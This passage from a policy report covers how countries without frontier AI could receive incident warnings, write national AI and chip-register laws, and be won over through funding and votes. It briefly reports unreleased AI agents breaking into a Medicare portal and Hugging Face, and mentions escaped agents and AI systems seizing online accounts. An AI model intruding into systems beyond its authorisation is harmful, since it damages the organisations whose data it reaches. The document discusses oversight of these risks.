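| 0 hours | The 24-hour deadline starts. | OpenAI went on investigating. |
| 24 hours | A short notice reaches Australia's contact point, the US authority and the international body. | OpenAI sent its first email after 29 days. |
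| 26 hours | The officer on duty confirms receipt and calls Services Australia and ASD. | Staff opened the email 35 hours after it arrived. ASD heard after more than five days. |
| 30 hours | Services Australia takes the portal offline and tests it for the flaw. | The portal went offline on day 34. |
| 3 days | Australia finishes its assessment and tells ministers and the AI Safety Institute. | The institute heard on day 38. |
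| 4 days | The body warns every contact point to check similar public data portals. | OpenAI notified affected organisations itself. |
| 30 days | OpenAI files its full report. | Australian staff opened the first email. |

Closing the portal before anyone had confirmed the flaw would have inconvenienced some researchers for a few days. A hospital would face a harder decision about its patient records system, and staff might prefer to keep it running under close watch. The contact point should therefore pass on the warning and let the people who run the system decide whether to shut it down.

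Meeting these deadlines also requires somebody to answer at two in the morning. Australia has a security centre that is staffed around the clock, but the email still went unread for a day and a half. Country A and its neighbours could share a duty desk, whose staff would take the first call and find the right official. The body could test every contact point with an unannounced message twice a year and publish the response times. These tests would cost less than the health regulations' long questionnaires, and countries would find it harder to exaggerate their results.

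The procedure still relies on developers to report against their own interests. In its early advice, the Australian committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents directly (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). These experts would give governments a second source if a company chose to delay its own report.

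### Which rules would alert Country A

Several laws already require incident reports, but the reports go to the government that made the law. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office in Brussels and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code that OpenAI has signed gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches and two days to report severe disruption of critical infrastructure. It is debatable whether these rules cover an unreleased model that opens files outside the EU.

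Since January 2026, California has required AI incidents to be reported to its emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Its definition of an incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably excludes the Medicare breach. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and sets a limit of 72 hours. Britain has no general duty to report AI incidents. A committee of MPs listed this among ten weaknesses in the country's safeguards and called for an international convention, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

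The new channel between the United States and China lets each warn the other about serious incidents, but neither has promised to warn anyone else. Woods wants the G20, a group of major economies, to set up expert groups on cyberattacks and biological threats without waiting for a treaty, even if the United States or China stays out. Firms, researchers and governments could report to these groups, and G20 members would arrange meetings in their own regions. The African Union has been a G20 member since 2023, so warnings could reach African governments through it, but only if someone passed them on promptly.

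Singapore's proposed UN convention would start with comparable testing methods and incident reports across borders. By late November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration supporting it. They argue that countries without major AI laboratories are putting AI into public services with no say over how developers build it (Biometric Update).

| Rule or proposal | Who hears first | Would Country A's government hear? |
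|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office and EU governments | No, unless they choose to tell it |
| California and New York laws | State offices | No |
| US–China channel | Washington and Beijing | No |
| Planned Australian law | The Australian government | No, though it could pass a similar law |
| Call for control of frontier models | The governments that take part | Perhaps, if it joined |
| G20 expert groups | G20 members | Perhaps, through a regional meeting |
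| Singapore's UN convention | Probably all parties | Yes, if it joined and the final text required it |

Copying the Australian law would help Country A less than it helps Australia. The planned penalties matter to OpenAI because it wants Australian customers and may want to train models there, but the company could leave Country A's market with negligible loss. Country A would be better off if the EU, California and New York added one sentence to their existing rules, requiring a developer that has to report an incident to also notify the government of any other affected country at the same time. That wouldn't need a treaty, and the developer would already have written the report.

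## Writing national law and setting up an authority

A warning from abroad is of little use unless somebody in the country has the power to act on it. Suppose a developer told Country B that a client in one of its data centres was running stolen model parameters. An official could telephone the operator, but without a law requiring an answer, the operator could refuse. Treaties bind governments, but in many countries they give officials no power over private companies until parliament passes a law. National law can require owners to declare their chips, let customs officers hold shipments and give inspectors the right to enter buildings. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister couldn't find a law that would let him investigate data centre companies.

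### What Bengio asked US lawmakers to pass

In his Senate testimony of July 2023, Bengio named four factors that governments could influence to prevent serious harm from AI: who has access to a powerful system, whether it behaves as its operators intend, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. The measures he recommended roughly correspond to these factors.

- **Access:** Companies and people who work with highly capable systems would need a licence. Only licensed organisations could get the source code and trained models above a certain level of ability, and many of them would have to use the technology for the public good.
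- **Intended behaviour:** Developers would document their safety work before training, before release and afterwards, and independent auditors would check it. Governments would strictly regulate or ban risky training methods for very advanced AI, such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), until there was clear evidence of their safety.
- **Capability:** Developers would register any advanced model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and keep track of the data they used.
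- **Reach:** Highly capable systems would face limits on what they could do over the internet. Every email and social media account would belong to a person who had registered in person with an identity document, so that an AI system couldn't quickly take over large numbers of accounts.

Criminal law would back the bans on dangerous systems, and Bengio wanted closer scrutiny than governments apply to medicines, transport or nuclear power.

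He was speaking to lawmakers whose country has most of the leading developers, and much of the list would not suit Country A. Nobody there is training a frontier model or could audit one. Requiring a licence for access to trained models could even do harm, because Country A depends on open-weight models for any AI under its own control. Country A could more easily adopt the compute register and the criminal penalties.

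Bengio also recommended that Parliament set broad objectives in law and leave the details to regulations, which officials could change quickly. His example was Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that died in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended at the prime minister's request. The method still suits AI, where thresholds need yearly revision, but it gives ministers a lot of discretion, which is a danger in countries with weak courts.

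### Chemical weapons laws after 28 years

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, obliges each of its 193 members to pass national laws, including the many that have never had a chemical weapon. In 2013 members agreed on a minimum for countries with no chemical weapons and no chemical plants to declare. The OPCW, which runs the convention, calls this a move from a "one-size-fits-all" to a "tailor-made" approach. Its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists what such a country needs: definitions, controls on listed chemicals and trade in them, prohibitions, penalties, a power to make regulations, and a national authority. Its criminal law must also apply to its citizens abroad. A country with plants to declare needs more, including a licensing system for the most dangerous chemicals, a right of entry for inspectors, and protection for confidential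 information.

Countries have been slow to pass even the minimum laws. The number with laws covering the whole minimum rose from 107 in 2013 to 130 in July 2025, or about two a year. At that pace, the other 63 would finish in about 2058. Of those 63, 36 had laws covering part of the minimum and 27 had reported none. All 23 members in Eastern Europe had complete laws, compared with 25 of 52 in Africa. Lack of money doesn't fully explain the gaps, because Andorra, Iceland and San Marino, which are wealthy, also had them.

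Every member except Somalia has at least named an authority. But according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2012), a government can meet this requirement just by sending in one person's contact details.

The OPCW says laws are delayed because governments have more urgent business, ministers who understood the subject are replaced after elections, and staff leave without passing on what they knew. It also says that ministries fail to coordinate and that a few countries have nobody with the expertise to write the bill. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned their drafts and are starting again. Of the 27 countries that had reported no law, only nine answered the OPCW's 2025 request for an update.

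An action plan in 2003 sped up reporting. The number of African members that had told the OPCW about their laws rose from 6 in 2002 to 18 in 2005 and 28 in 2012. Passing laws took longer, and in 2012 only 12 African members had legislation that met all the plan's criteria, which differ somewhat from those in use since 2013. The organisation now reviews draft bills, pairs experienced authorities with newer ones and holds regional conferences on getting a bill through parliament. It recently invited four senior decision makers from one country to persuade them that the law mattered.

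Amending national laws is slow too. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added chemicals to its most restricted list in 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm for only 82 countries that the change had taken effect in national law. Some governments had copied the old list into their laws and had to amend them, whereas a law that refers directly to the convention's list can update automatically. An AI law should likewise refer to an international list of chip types and compute thresholds, because these will change far more often than the list of chemicals.

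### When the Security Council ordered every state to legislate

The UN Security Council tried a faster method in April 2004. Its Resolution 1540 requires "all States to adopt and enforce appropriate laws" to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors (quoted in WorldECR, *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’*, 2022). It applies even to countries that have never had such weapons, because smugglers can work from anywhere. Bengio makes a similar argument for AI laws in every country.

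Several governments shared the aim but disputed the Council's right to impose it. The United Nations' *Concerns over Draft's Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent* records the debate held six days before the vote. India objected that the Council was assuming new powers of legislation, and South Africa thought it unjust for the Council to make every country change its laws. Brazil wanted the text to respect the independence of national congresses. France replied that the Council would set the goals and leave each state to choose its own penalties. Britain argued that only the Council could act quickly enough, and that any use of force would need a separate decision.

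According to the UN Security Council's record of the meeting, Pakistan voted for the draft after the sponsors had revised it three times, but repeated that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". The lawyers Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst also call the resolution "legislative" in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, and note that states usually settle such matters by agreement. France answered that governments could decide how to write their laws, but the 15 Council members had still required all 191 UN members at the time to have them.

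The number of laws grew quickly. The Security Council's 1540 Committee tracks them, and its *Report of the Committee established pursuant to Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2011) counted at least 140 states with laws against the spread of these weapons, up from 65 in 2006. The average number of measures recorded per country rose from 93 in 2008 to 128 in 2011. Some of this increase may reflect better records, since the committee's experts filled in the forms themselves for countries that had sent no report.

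This count measures something different from the OPCW's, so it doesn't show that progress was much faster than under the chemical convention. A country could join the 140 with a few prohibitions, while the OPCW's 130 have passed a whole set of measures. Many governments also already had chemical weapons laws, which they could report under the resolution.

The 1540 Committee (2016) found that dealing directly with governments produced the best results, such as first reports and national action plans. Regional organisations helped with 13 of the 24 action plans submitted since 2011. Over the same period, recorded measures grew by 7 per cent on average and by almost 12 per cent among the countries with the fewest, although countries that start with few measures need fewer new ones to reach the same percentage. Enforcement improved more slowly than prohibitions.

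Practical help was the weak point, as only 14 countries had requested it through the committee since the previous review. Each request received about three responses on average. The committee was more hopeful about a 2016 conference in Addis Ababa, where 12 of the 16 African countries that had asked for help could meet possible providers in person.

The Security Council is unlikely to adopt a similar resolution on AI soon, because the United States or China could veto it. If it did, judging by the 1540 figures, most parliaments would probably pass a ban within a few years, but far fewer governments would be ready to enforce it.

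### A statute in eight parts

Under the chemical convention, most countries pass a short law and hosts take on extra duties. This division would suit AI well. The table applies it to the three invented countries, using the three monitoring levels proposed earlier.

| Part of the law | Country A (16 chips) | Country B (2,000 chips) | Country C (50,000 chips) | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
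| Definitions | A few terms, with chip types taken from an international list | Also a method for counting the compute in a training run | Also a test of who controls the chips and who ultimately owns a client | A general definition of AI |
| Register | One declaration of all chips, and notice of large purchases | Clusters of more than 100 chips, updated every year | The same, updated every three months | Home computers and the names of people who use models |
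| Customer checks | None | Checks on anyone who rents enough chips for a run above 10²⁵ FLOP | Checks on every large client, whatever its nationality | Small customers and the content of clients' files |
| Incident duty | Public bodies and chip owners report to one contact point | Operators of large clusters must also act on warnings | Foreign developers that train models there must also report | Ordinary faults and outages |
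| Powers of entry | A visit with a court order if there is a specific doubt | A few planned visits a year, and short-notice visits if needed | Regular visits, and monitoring equipment at the largest sites | Routine searches of homes and small offices |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for reports to the authority or the international body | The same, with explicit cover for government employees | The same, even if a contract with a client demands secrecy | Cash rewards, at least at first |
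| Penalties | Fines for false declarations, and prison for knowingly helping with an attack | Also a daily fine for each undeclared chip | Also a power to disconnect the chips | Prison for late paperwork |
| Sharing abroad | The national chip total and incident notices | Also the register and notices of large runs | Also reports on large clients, sent to the provider's home government | Personal data and model parameters |

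Country A's parliament could pass all three sets of duties at once, with a clause that brings the heavier ones into force when the country reaches the next level. If the government approved a large data centre, the rules would be ready before the chips arrived. Leaving the heavier duties for a second law would be risky, given how long the chemical laws have taken.

Country A also needs the rule on citizens abroad. Someone in Country A who strips the safeguards from a model to use it in an attack may do so on a rented chip in another country, where Country A's inspectors have no power. If the offence covers citizens wherever they are, prosecutors can at least bring a case after another government sends them the evidence.

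Fines have to be large enough to deter companies. Suppose an operator in Country C hides 1,000 chips and rents them out at $2 an hour each. It takes in $48,000 a day, so it could earn back a fixed fine of $100,000 in just over two days. A fine of $100 per chip per day would come to $100,000 a day, about twice what it takes in. The authority should waive the fine for honest mistakes that the owner voluntarily reports.

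Government computers are the hardest to include, because ministries of defence will want an exemption. A complete exemption would allow a government to hide a large training project by placing it under military control. A reasonable compromise would be to count military chips in the national total and let inspectors confirm the number without giving them access to the work done on them, though some governments would probably refuse even that.

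Officials may also need explicit permission to pass on company information, since many countries punish civil servants who reveal it. The law should name the foreign offices that can receive each type of report and require them to keep it confidential. Otherwise, a cautious official in Country C may delay sending a report about a suspicious client while lawyers decide whether sending it would be a crime.

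### What AI laws in these countries cover

Vietnam has one of the most detailed AI laws in a country without frontier AI. On 1 March 2026, it became the first comprehensive AI law to take effect in Southeast Asia, according to Le (2026), in *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control*. The law draws on the EU's AI Act and sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. As Mondaq's *A Closer Look At Vietnam's New AI Law* explains, it covers developers who train or fine-tune models as well as companies that sell or use them. It doesn't apply to work done solely for defence, security or cryptography.

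In Vietnam, a company classifies its own AI system before putting it into use. If the risk is high, the company notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology through an online portal and has the system assessed. Dang and Le, in *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system*, report that the government lists nearly 50 types of high-risk system, in fields such as education, banking, health care and law. Some need a certificate from an outside body, but companies may assess the others themselves. Massmann (2026), in *Vietnam*, adds that the law sets duties for serious incidents and requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to have at least a contact point in the country.

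Much of this would help an international agreement, especially the incident duty and the local contacts. But the law sorts systems mainly by how people use them. Vietnam News Agency's *AI Law takes effect, anchors national governance framework* gives five criteria for the high-risk list: effects on rights, effects on safety and security, the field of use, the degree of automation, and the scale of possible harm. Training compute is not among them. The strictest duties apply only to listed systems, so a model that could help make a biological weapon would not be subject to them unless it matched an entry on the list.

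Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law in November 2025 that sorts systems by risk and bans some uses, such as manipulating people's behaviour. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024, but it still needed the lower house's approval. The bill comes closer to addressing frontier risk, because it would require developers of general-purpose systems to assess whether their systems could cause systemic harm. India published guidelines in November 2025 that rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. Kenya launched a national AI strategy in March 2025, but the strategy can't legally require anyone to declare their chips.

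South Korea, whose developers are closer to the frontier than those in any of these five countries, does use a compute threshold. Its AI law took effect in January 2026 and applies extra safety duties to models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, which is too high a threshold to be of much use in Country B. Malaysia's draft law on data centres, which provides for reports on chip imports and large customers, is closer to what Countries B and C need, though it isn't a general AI law.

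Governments wrote these texts mainly to protect their own citizens from faulty or deceptive AI. They could add a chip register and a duty to share information through a short separate law, without revising the existing texts. Countries' record of implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that some would do this sooner than others. According to the OPCW, by July 2025 Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Brazil and India had laws covering all the minimum measures, but Kenya had only a draft.

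### Laws without enough staff

A government can copy a foreign law in a few months, but training the people who apply it may take years. Vietnam drafted its law in three months, and Le reports that a software industry group, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained that companies had too little time to study it. A small country that copied Vietnam's system of classification and certificates would need assessors for dozens of kinds of product before it could examine any training runs.

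A law that exists mainly on paper is easy to recognise. The authority has no budget of its own, the regulations that should contain the details never appear, and nobody replies at the contact address. After two or three years, the authority has not carried out an inspection or questioned a declaration. Counting the laws passed does not detect these problems, so an international body should also ask how many inspections and checks each authority made in the past year.

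Model laws help countries draft their own, provided they come with the regulations, forms and training needed to apply them. They should also be short. Country A could start with the chip declaration and the contact point, which two trained officials could handle alongside other duties, and leave the rest until it has more staff.

Some tasks are too large even for that. A week has 168 hours, so a desk that is open around the clock needs at least four full-time people, or five or six to cover holidays. If six countries shared the desk, each would have to pay for about one person. Five small eastern Caribbean states set a precedent in 2000, when they agreed to set up a joint telecommunications authority, ECTEL. Its specialists review licence applications, but each government decides whether to grant a licence. A regional AI office could work the same way, although Country C might not want to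 share its client list with officials from a neighbour that competes with it for data centres.

### Authorities that depend on the companies they oversee

An authority with plenty of staff can still be unable to contradict a large operator if it depends on that operator. Suppose Country C funds its authority with a fee per chip and one company owns 40,000 of the 50,000 chips. That company would pay 80 per cent of the budget. The dependence may also be technical, if only the company's engineers can explain its records, or political, if the ministry that inspects data centres also has to attract them. Vietnam's law combines the two roles to some extent, since it regulates AI companies and also entitles them to the highest level of state incentives, according to Vietnam News Agency. This makes independent checks more important, though it doesn't prove that supervision there is weak.

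Warning signs include reports that repeat the company's own figures, inspections the company always knows about in advance, and officials who regularly leave to work for it. Simple remedies include putting the fees into the general budget, with parliament fixing the authority's share for several years, and having the inspectors work for a different ministry from the one that promotes investment.

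Technical dependence is harder to reduce, because Country C can't match the salaries of frontier AI companies. It could share evaluators with other countries instead. In 2013 the medicines regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began assessing new medicines together, while each country still decided whether to approve them. A similar team could examine large training runs in several host countries and would depend less on any one operator.

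When countries share an evaluator, a mistake it makes can also spread to all of them. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and regulators in other countries relied heavily on the American certificate. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Countries that share an AI evaluator should therefore see the evidence behind its conclusions and occasionally have a different team repeat a test.

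### Surveillance under the name of safety

A government could use an AI safety law as an excuse to watch its critics. Vietnam's law forbids people to spread forged material that threatens national security or public order. Le quotes two lawyers who believe the deliberately broad prohibitions give local authorities "extensive enforcement powers". Broad powers aren't evidence of abuse, but a journalist would have reason to worry about who decides what is forged.

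Bengio's proposal for identity checks on every account would be particularly dangerous in such a country. The checks might make it harder for AI systems to open thousands of accounts, but they would also end anonymous criticism of the government. Experience with mobile phones gives some reason to doubt the benefit too. Mexico made phone users register in 2009 to help the police fight crime, and repealed the rule three years later after a review found that it hadn't helped to prevent or solve the crimes it targeted.

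One way to detect misuse of an authority's powers is to compare the data it collects with the data it needs for monitoring. Counting chips requires their serial numbers and owners, and checking customers requires the names of companies that rent thousands of chips. Neither requires a list of people who downloaded a model or a copy of what they typed. If an authority demands such records from everyone, it probably wants them for another purpose.

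The statute can forbid the authority to collect the names of users, and forbid the police to use the register without a court order. If investigators suspect a particular person of planning an attack, they can apply for a warrant as they would in any other case. The authority should publish how often it entered premises and how often it gave information to the police. Where judges approve whatever the government asks for, these safeguards will be weak, and it is safer not to create records of users. For Country A, that means a register of 16 chips and their owners, without users' names.

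## Winning countries' consent and sharing the cost

Country A's parliament has little reason to hurry even a short AI law, because most of the danger comes from companies in other countries. Its government would want something in return for passing one. In September 2026, leaders of many countries in a similar position told the UN they wanted a greater say in AI governance. Bangladesh's foreign minister counted 128 delegations that raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

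### What governments said at the UN

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from 11 governments, several of which wanted a share in writing the rules. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that every state should have the chance to shape them because AI will affect them all. South Africa's foreign minister wanted the same for Africa and mentioned the continent's critical minerals, which give it something to bargain with. The Democratic Republic of Congo's prime minister made a similar point about cobalt and supported a proposed fund for building AI capacity. Dunya News reports that the country's foreign minister told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere".

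Other governments emphasized access more. Bangladesh's prime minister asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models, a right that would be hard to reconcile with a low limit on training runs.

They disagreed much more about the danger. Pakistan's foreign minister took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", by which he meant a few countries or companies controlling access. Nigeria's vice president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." President Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively. But President Erdoğan of Türkiye called a common legal framework long overdue and urged faster work on a UN convention, four days before Singapore made its own proposal.

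The Global South therefore has no single position for a negotiator to satisfy. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, expect developing countries to cooperate loosely on particular issues, such as affordable computing power and open models, rather than form a bloc. None of the passages Jahangir and Hendrix quote deals with inspectors, so it is hard to tell how many of these governments would let them in.

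The Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models comes closer to the subject. Its 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Seven of those countries could count as part of the Global South:

- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **Asia:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

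This count is generous, because Singapore and the two Gulf states are rich and Türkiye is partly in Europe. At its launch, the call had no signatories from Latin America or the least developed countries (the UN's category for the poorest). Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed it either, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

The signatories want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation of models. They also say that stronger oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. Norway's prime minister compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But signing committed the signatories to little. The call isn't binding, creates no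 agency and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. Kenya's signature shows an interest in oversight, but Kenya has not yet agreed to open its data centres to inspection.

### Who has joined China's organisation

WAICO, the organisation that China set up in Shanghai, has more members from the Global South. The first 29 signatories included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela (The Straits Times, *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). The number of signatories reached 38 by mid-August.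 In November Xinhua reported that China was the first member to ratify the agreement.

Anna Sytnik, a member of the BRICS–Russia Expert Council, describes WAICO's terms in a column for the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Each member has one vote in WAICO's council. Members try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, so 26 of the 38 could decide. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its members pay annual dues, and its council can also accept money from governments, companies and individuals.

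The equal votes may not give members equal influence. Sytnik notes that the agreement does not limit one donor's share of the money, require a public list of donors or set up a permanent body of independent experts. A government that pays for most of the staff and projects could have far more influence than its single vote gives it. China hosts the headquarters and has the most to give, so the other members have good reason to ask for a limit on any one donor's share.

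China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and offered 30 of those countries its MAZU weather-warning system. Split equally among about 130 developing countries, the training places would number fewer than 40 each, which is modest but would greatly strengthen an office like Country A's.

Joining WAICO doesn't commit a country to China's side. South Africa and Kazakhstan joined it and also signed the Finnish and Norwegian call. Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, in June. According to Sytnik, US officials have drafted a warning that countries that also join WAICO could lose their place in the alliance. If the US adopted that policy, smaller governments would have to choose between the two groups, and a monitoring agreement identified with either power would lose many of them.

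### The case against joining

American companies, not anyone in Country A, built the agents that broke into Medicare and Hugging Face, and American investors will collect most of the profit. Cai and Guan cite a count of about 260 data centres in Africa, less than 6 per cent of the number in the United States. A poor country could object that by registering its chips, training officials and admitting inspectors, it is paying to deal with a problem that others created. Climate treaties recognise a similar complaint by asking more of the countries that industrialised first, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also drawn the comparison with climate change.

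This is a strong argument about who should pay, but someone in Country A still has to act. If a criminal there strips the safeguards from a released model, the American developer can't search the suspect's house or make an arrest. But the developer's government can pay for police training, and developers can be liable for damage their systems cause abroad. Country A could reasonably refuse to pay for inspections of foreign laboratories and still agree to respond to their warnings.

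Pakistan's worry about gatekeeping has a precedent in the NPT, which recognises only countries that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. India refused to join, partly because it considered this division unfair. An AI treaty could create a similar division without naming any countries. Suppose it banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP tomorrow. American and Chinese companies would keep the models they had already trained, along with the staff and chips to resume work if the ban ended. Country B would have to give up its plans for a national model just as one became affordable, and might rent the leaders' models indefinitely.

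A defender of the ban can reply that it would stop the leading countries too. During the ban, other countries could train more engineers and build useful products on existing models, so the gap in practical ability might narrow. That reply depends on the leaders actually stopping and on everyone having access to the existing models. It is least convincing for the draft treaty in which only the United States and China sit on the Council, since those two would decide when the ban ended.

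Monitoring without a ban is much easier to defend. Under the three levels proposed earlier, Country B gives notice of a large training run but doesn't need permission for it. Negotiators could reduce the remaining risk of gatekeeping by applying the same rule to the same number of chips everywhere, and by making any limit on training expire after five years unless members renewed it. A government that still feared gatekeeping could then vote against renewal.

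Some critics accept that frontier AI is dangerous but think other problems come first. An article in IPS Journal criticises the Security Council's September debate for leaving out AI's effects on jobs and inequality, which are already hurting people. Apart from government representatives, the speakers were technology executives and Bengio, and none were from the Global South. If a ministry has only two people who understand AI, working on chip declarations leaves them less time to fix a faulty welfare system or plan how to use AI in clinics. Dunya News reports an IMF estimate that AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade under the right conditions, and a finance minister may well prefer to work on those conditions.

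The best answer is to keep the duties small. Recording sixteen serial numbers takes an afternoon, and an official who receives warnings about escaped agents can also handle reports of AI-assisted fraud, which already harms citizens. Poor countries also have weaker computer defences, so a new kind of attack could hurt them early. But nobody has shown that frontier AI is the most urgent AI problem in Country A, and its government is entitled to spend most of the office's time on something else. African opinion is divided. A commentary in allAfrica supports an international AI safety authority, provided that Africa and other developing regions have a seat.

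### What the nuclear bargain delivered

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, made two promises to countries that gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. The first, in Article IV, was "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy. The second, in Article VI, was that all parties would negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

Help with peaceful nuclear technology has been useful but small. In the early 2020s the IAEA asked its members for about €90 million a year for technical cooperation, which supports work such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and water management. About 150 countries and territories receive this help, so the request averaged about €600,000 for each. Contributions are voluntary, and governments usually give most, but not always all, of what the agency asks for. Only about 30 countries have nuclear power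 stations, and South Africa has the only working one in Africa.

In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports agreed to let India buy civilian nuclear technology, although it had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments that had joined and agreed not to build such weapons could fairly ask what they had gained. Four of the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises have cut their stockpiles since the Cold War, but China has enlarged its own, and all five are still armed. They also don't have to accept the inspections required of the treaty's other members, though each has voluntarily opened some civilian sites.

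Yet about 190 countries joined, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. For many members, the main benefit was probably their neighbours' promise not to build a bomb. Monitoring AI offers less of this mutual reassurance. A country without frontier AI gains little security from an inspection in another such country, but it could gain a lot from one at a frontier laboratory in California or Hangzhou.

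### How the ozone fund paid for compliance

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which rich countries had produced and used most. China and India initially stayed out because they wanted refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people and did not see why they should pay extra for safer coolants.

In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries would pay developing countries' agreed extra costs of switching to substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. The initial budget was $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million, or about $320 million a year.

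The Montreal Protocol's terms addressed several complaints that governments now make about AI. Developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals had ten more years to phase them out, so rich countries had to act first. The committee that runs the protocol's Multilateral Fund has seven members from developing countries and seven from the others. If they can't agree, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group, so neither group can outvote the other. Contributions follow the UN scale of assessments rather than being voluntary. The fund also supports national ozone offices in more than 140 countries, with at least about $60,000 a year for the smallest.

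Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 98 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. The protocol's fund was better at winning consent than Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it paid for identifiable costs. A factory owner could calculate the price of new equipment, and an inspector could check that workers had destroyed the old machines. Article IV promised "the fullest possible exchange" of nuclear technology, but nobody could determine when a country had received it.

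But the ozone problem was also easier. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, the cost was moderate, and few governments thought their survival depended on the chemicals being banned. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the trade pressure. Nor did payment guarantee compliance. In 2018 scientists reported new emissions of a banned chemical, and later research traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the fund had paid for the phase-out. Air measurements revealed the cheating, and an AI agreement would have nothing as reliable to measure.

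### What an AI agreement could offer

An AI fund could copy the ozone fund most directly by paying for national offices, registers and inspectors' visits, because these costs are easy to define. Agreeing on how much a country loses by giving up a large training run would be harder, since nobody knows what the model would have earned. Governments will want benefits beyond having their expenses covered.

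**Supervised computing power.** Researchers in Country A could use chips abroad while the operator watched for large training runs. At $2 an hour each, 100 H100s running all year would cost about $1.75 million. This would give the country seven times its present computing power, but they would still need about eight years for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Giving 50 countries the same would cost $88 million a year. Their 5,000 chips together could complete that run in two months, so the operator would have to stop anyone from pooling them. The weakness of this offer is that the country would depend on the host, which could cut off the service or look at the researchers' work. Cai and Guan recommend contract terms that let a country change suppliers, and it should also have open models on its own machines for essential services.

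**Safe applications.** Voters can easily see the value of systems for weather warnings, medical diagnosis or teaching, and these systems are of little use to someone building a weapon. Bengio's offer of help with the UN's development goals is an example. But a government can already get such systems through WAICO without accepting inspections, so a monitoring body that offered only these would have to be much more generous than China.

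**Warnings and technical help.** If a frontier developer finds out how its model breaks into a hospital system, it could, before it releases the model, tell defenders in Country A how to repair the flaw. The developer has already paid for the test, so sharing the repair costs little. Such help is probably the best inducement for a poor country, because the country would get protection it can't produce itself, and that protection becomes more valuable as models become more capable.

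**Seats and votes.** A country needs a vote to protect the help it receives from later cuts, but Cai and Guan rightly argue that a seat is worth little if the government can't evaluate a model or get computing power. If every state had one vote and a simple majority could decide, countries without chips could set the rules for countries that have millions of them, and the United States and China would stay away. The ozone fund's double majority avoids this problem. For assessments of individual countries, IPS Journal points to the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, where one objection can't block a report. Under that rule, a powerful government could dispute an unfavorable assessment but couldn't veto it alone.

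Inspecting the leading powers first would answer the fairness objection better than any gift, and it would put the first inspectors where most frontier training takes place. Under an agreement, routine visits in Country B could begin only after inspectors have visited the largest American and Chinese sites. Incident reporting should start everywhere at once, since Country A benefits from it immediately. Inspections in Country C shouldn't wait either, because a foreign developer could complete a frontier run there in the meantime. The drawback is that either power could delay the visits in Country B by refusing its own, though Country B would then have good reason to refuse inspectors too.

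### What membership would cost

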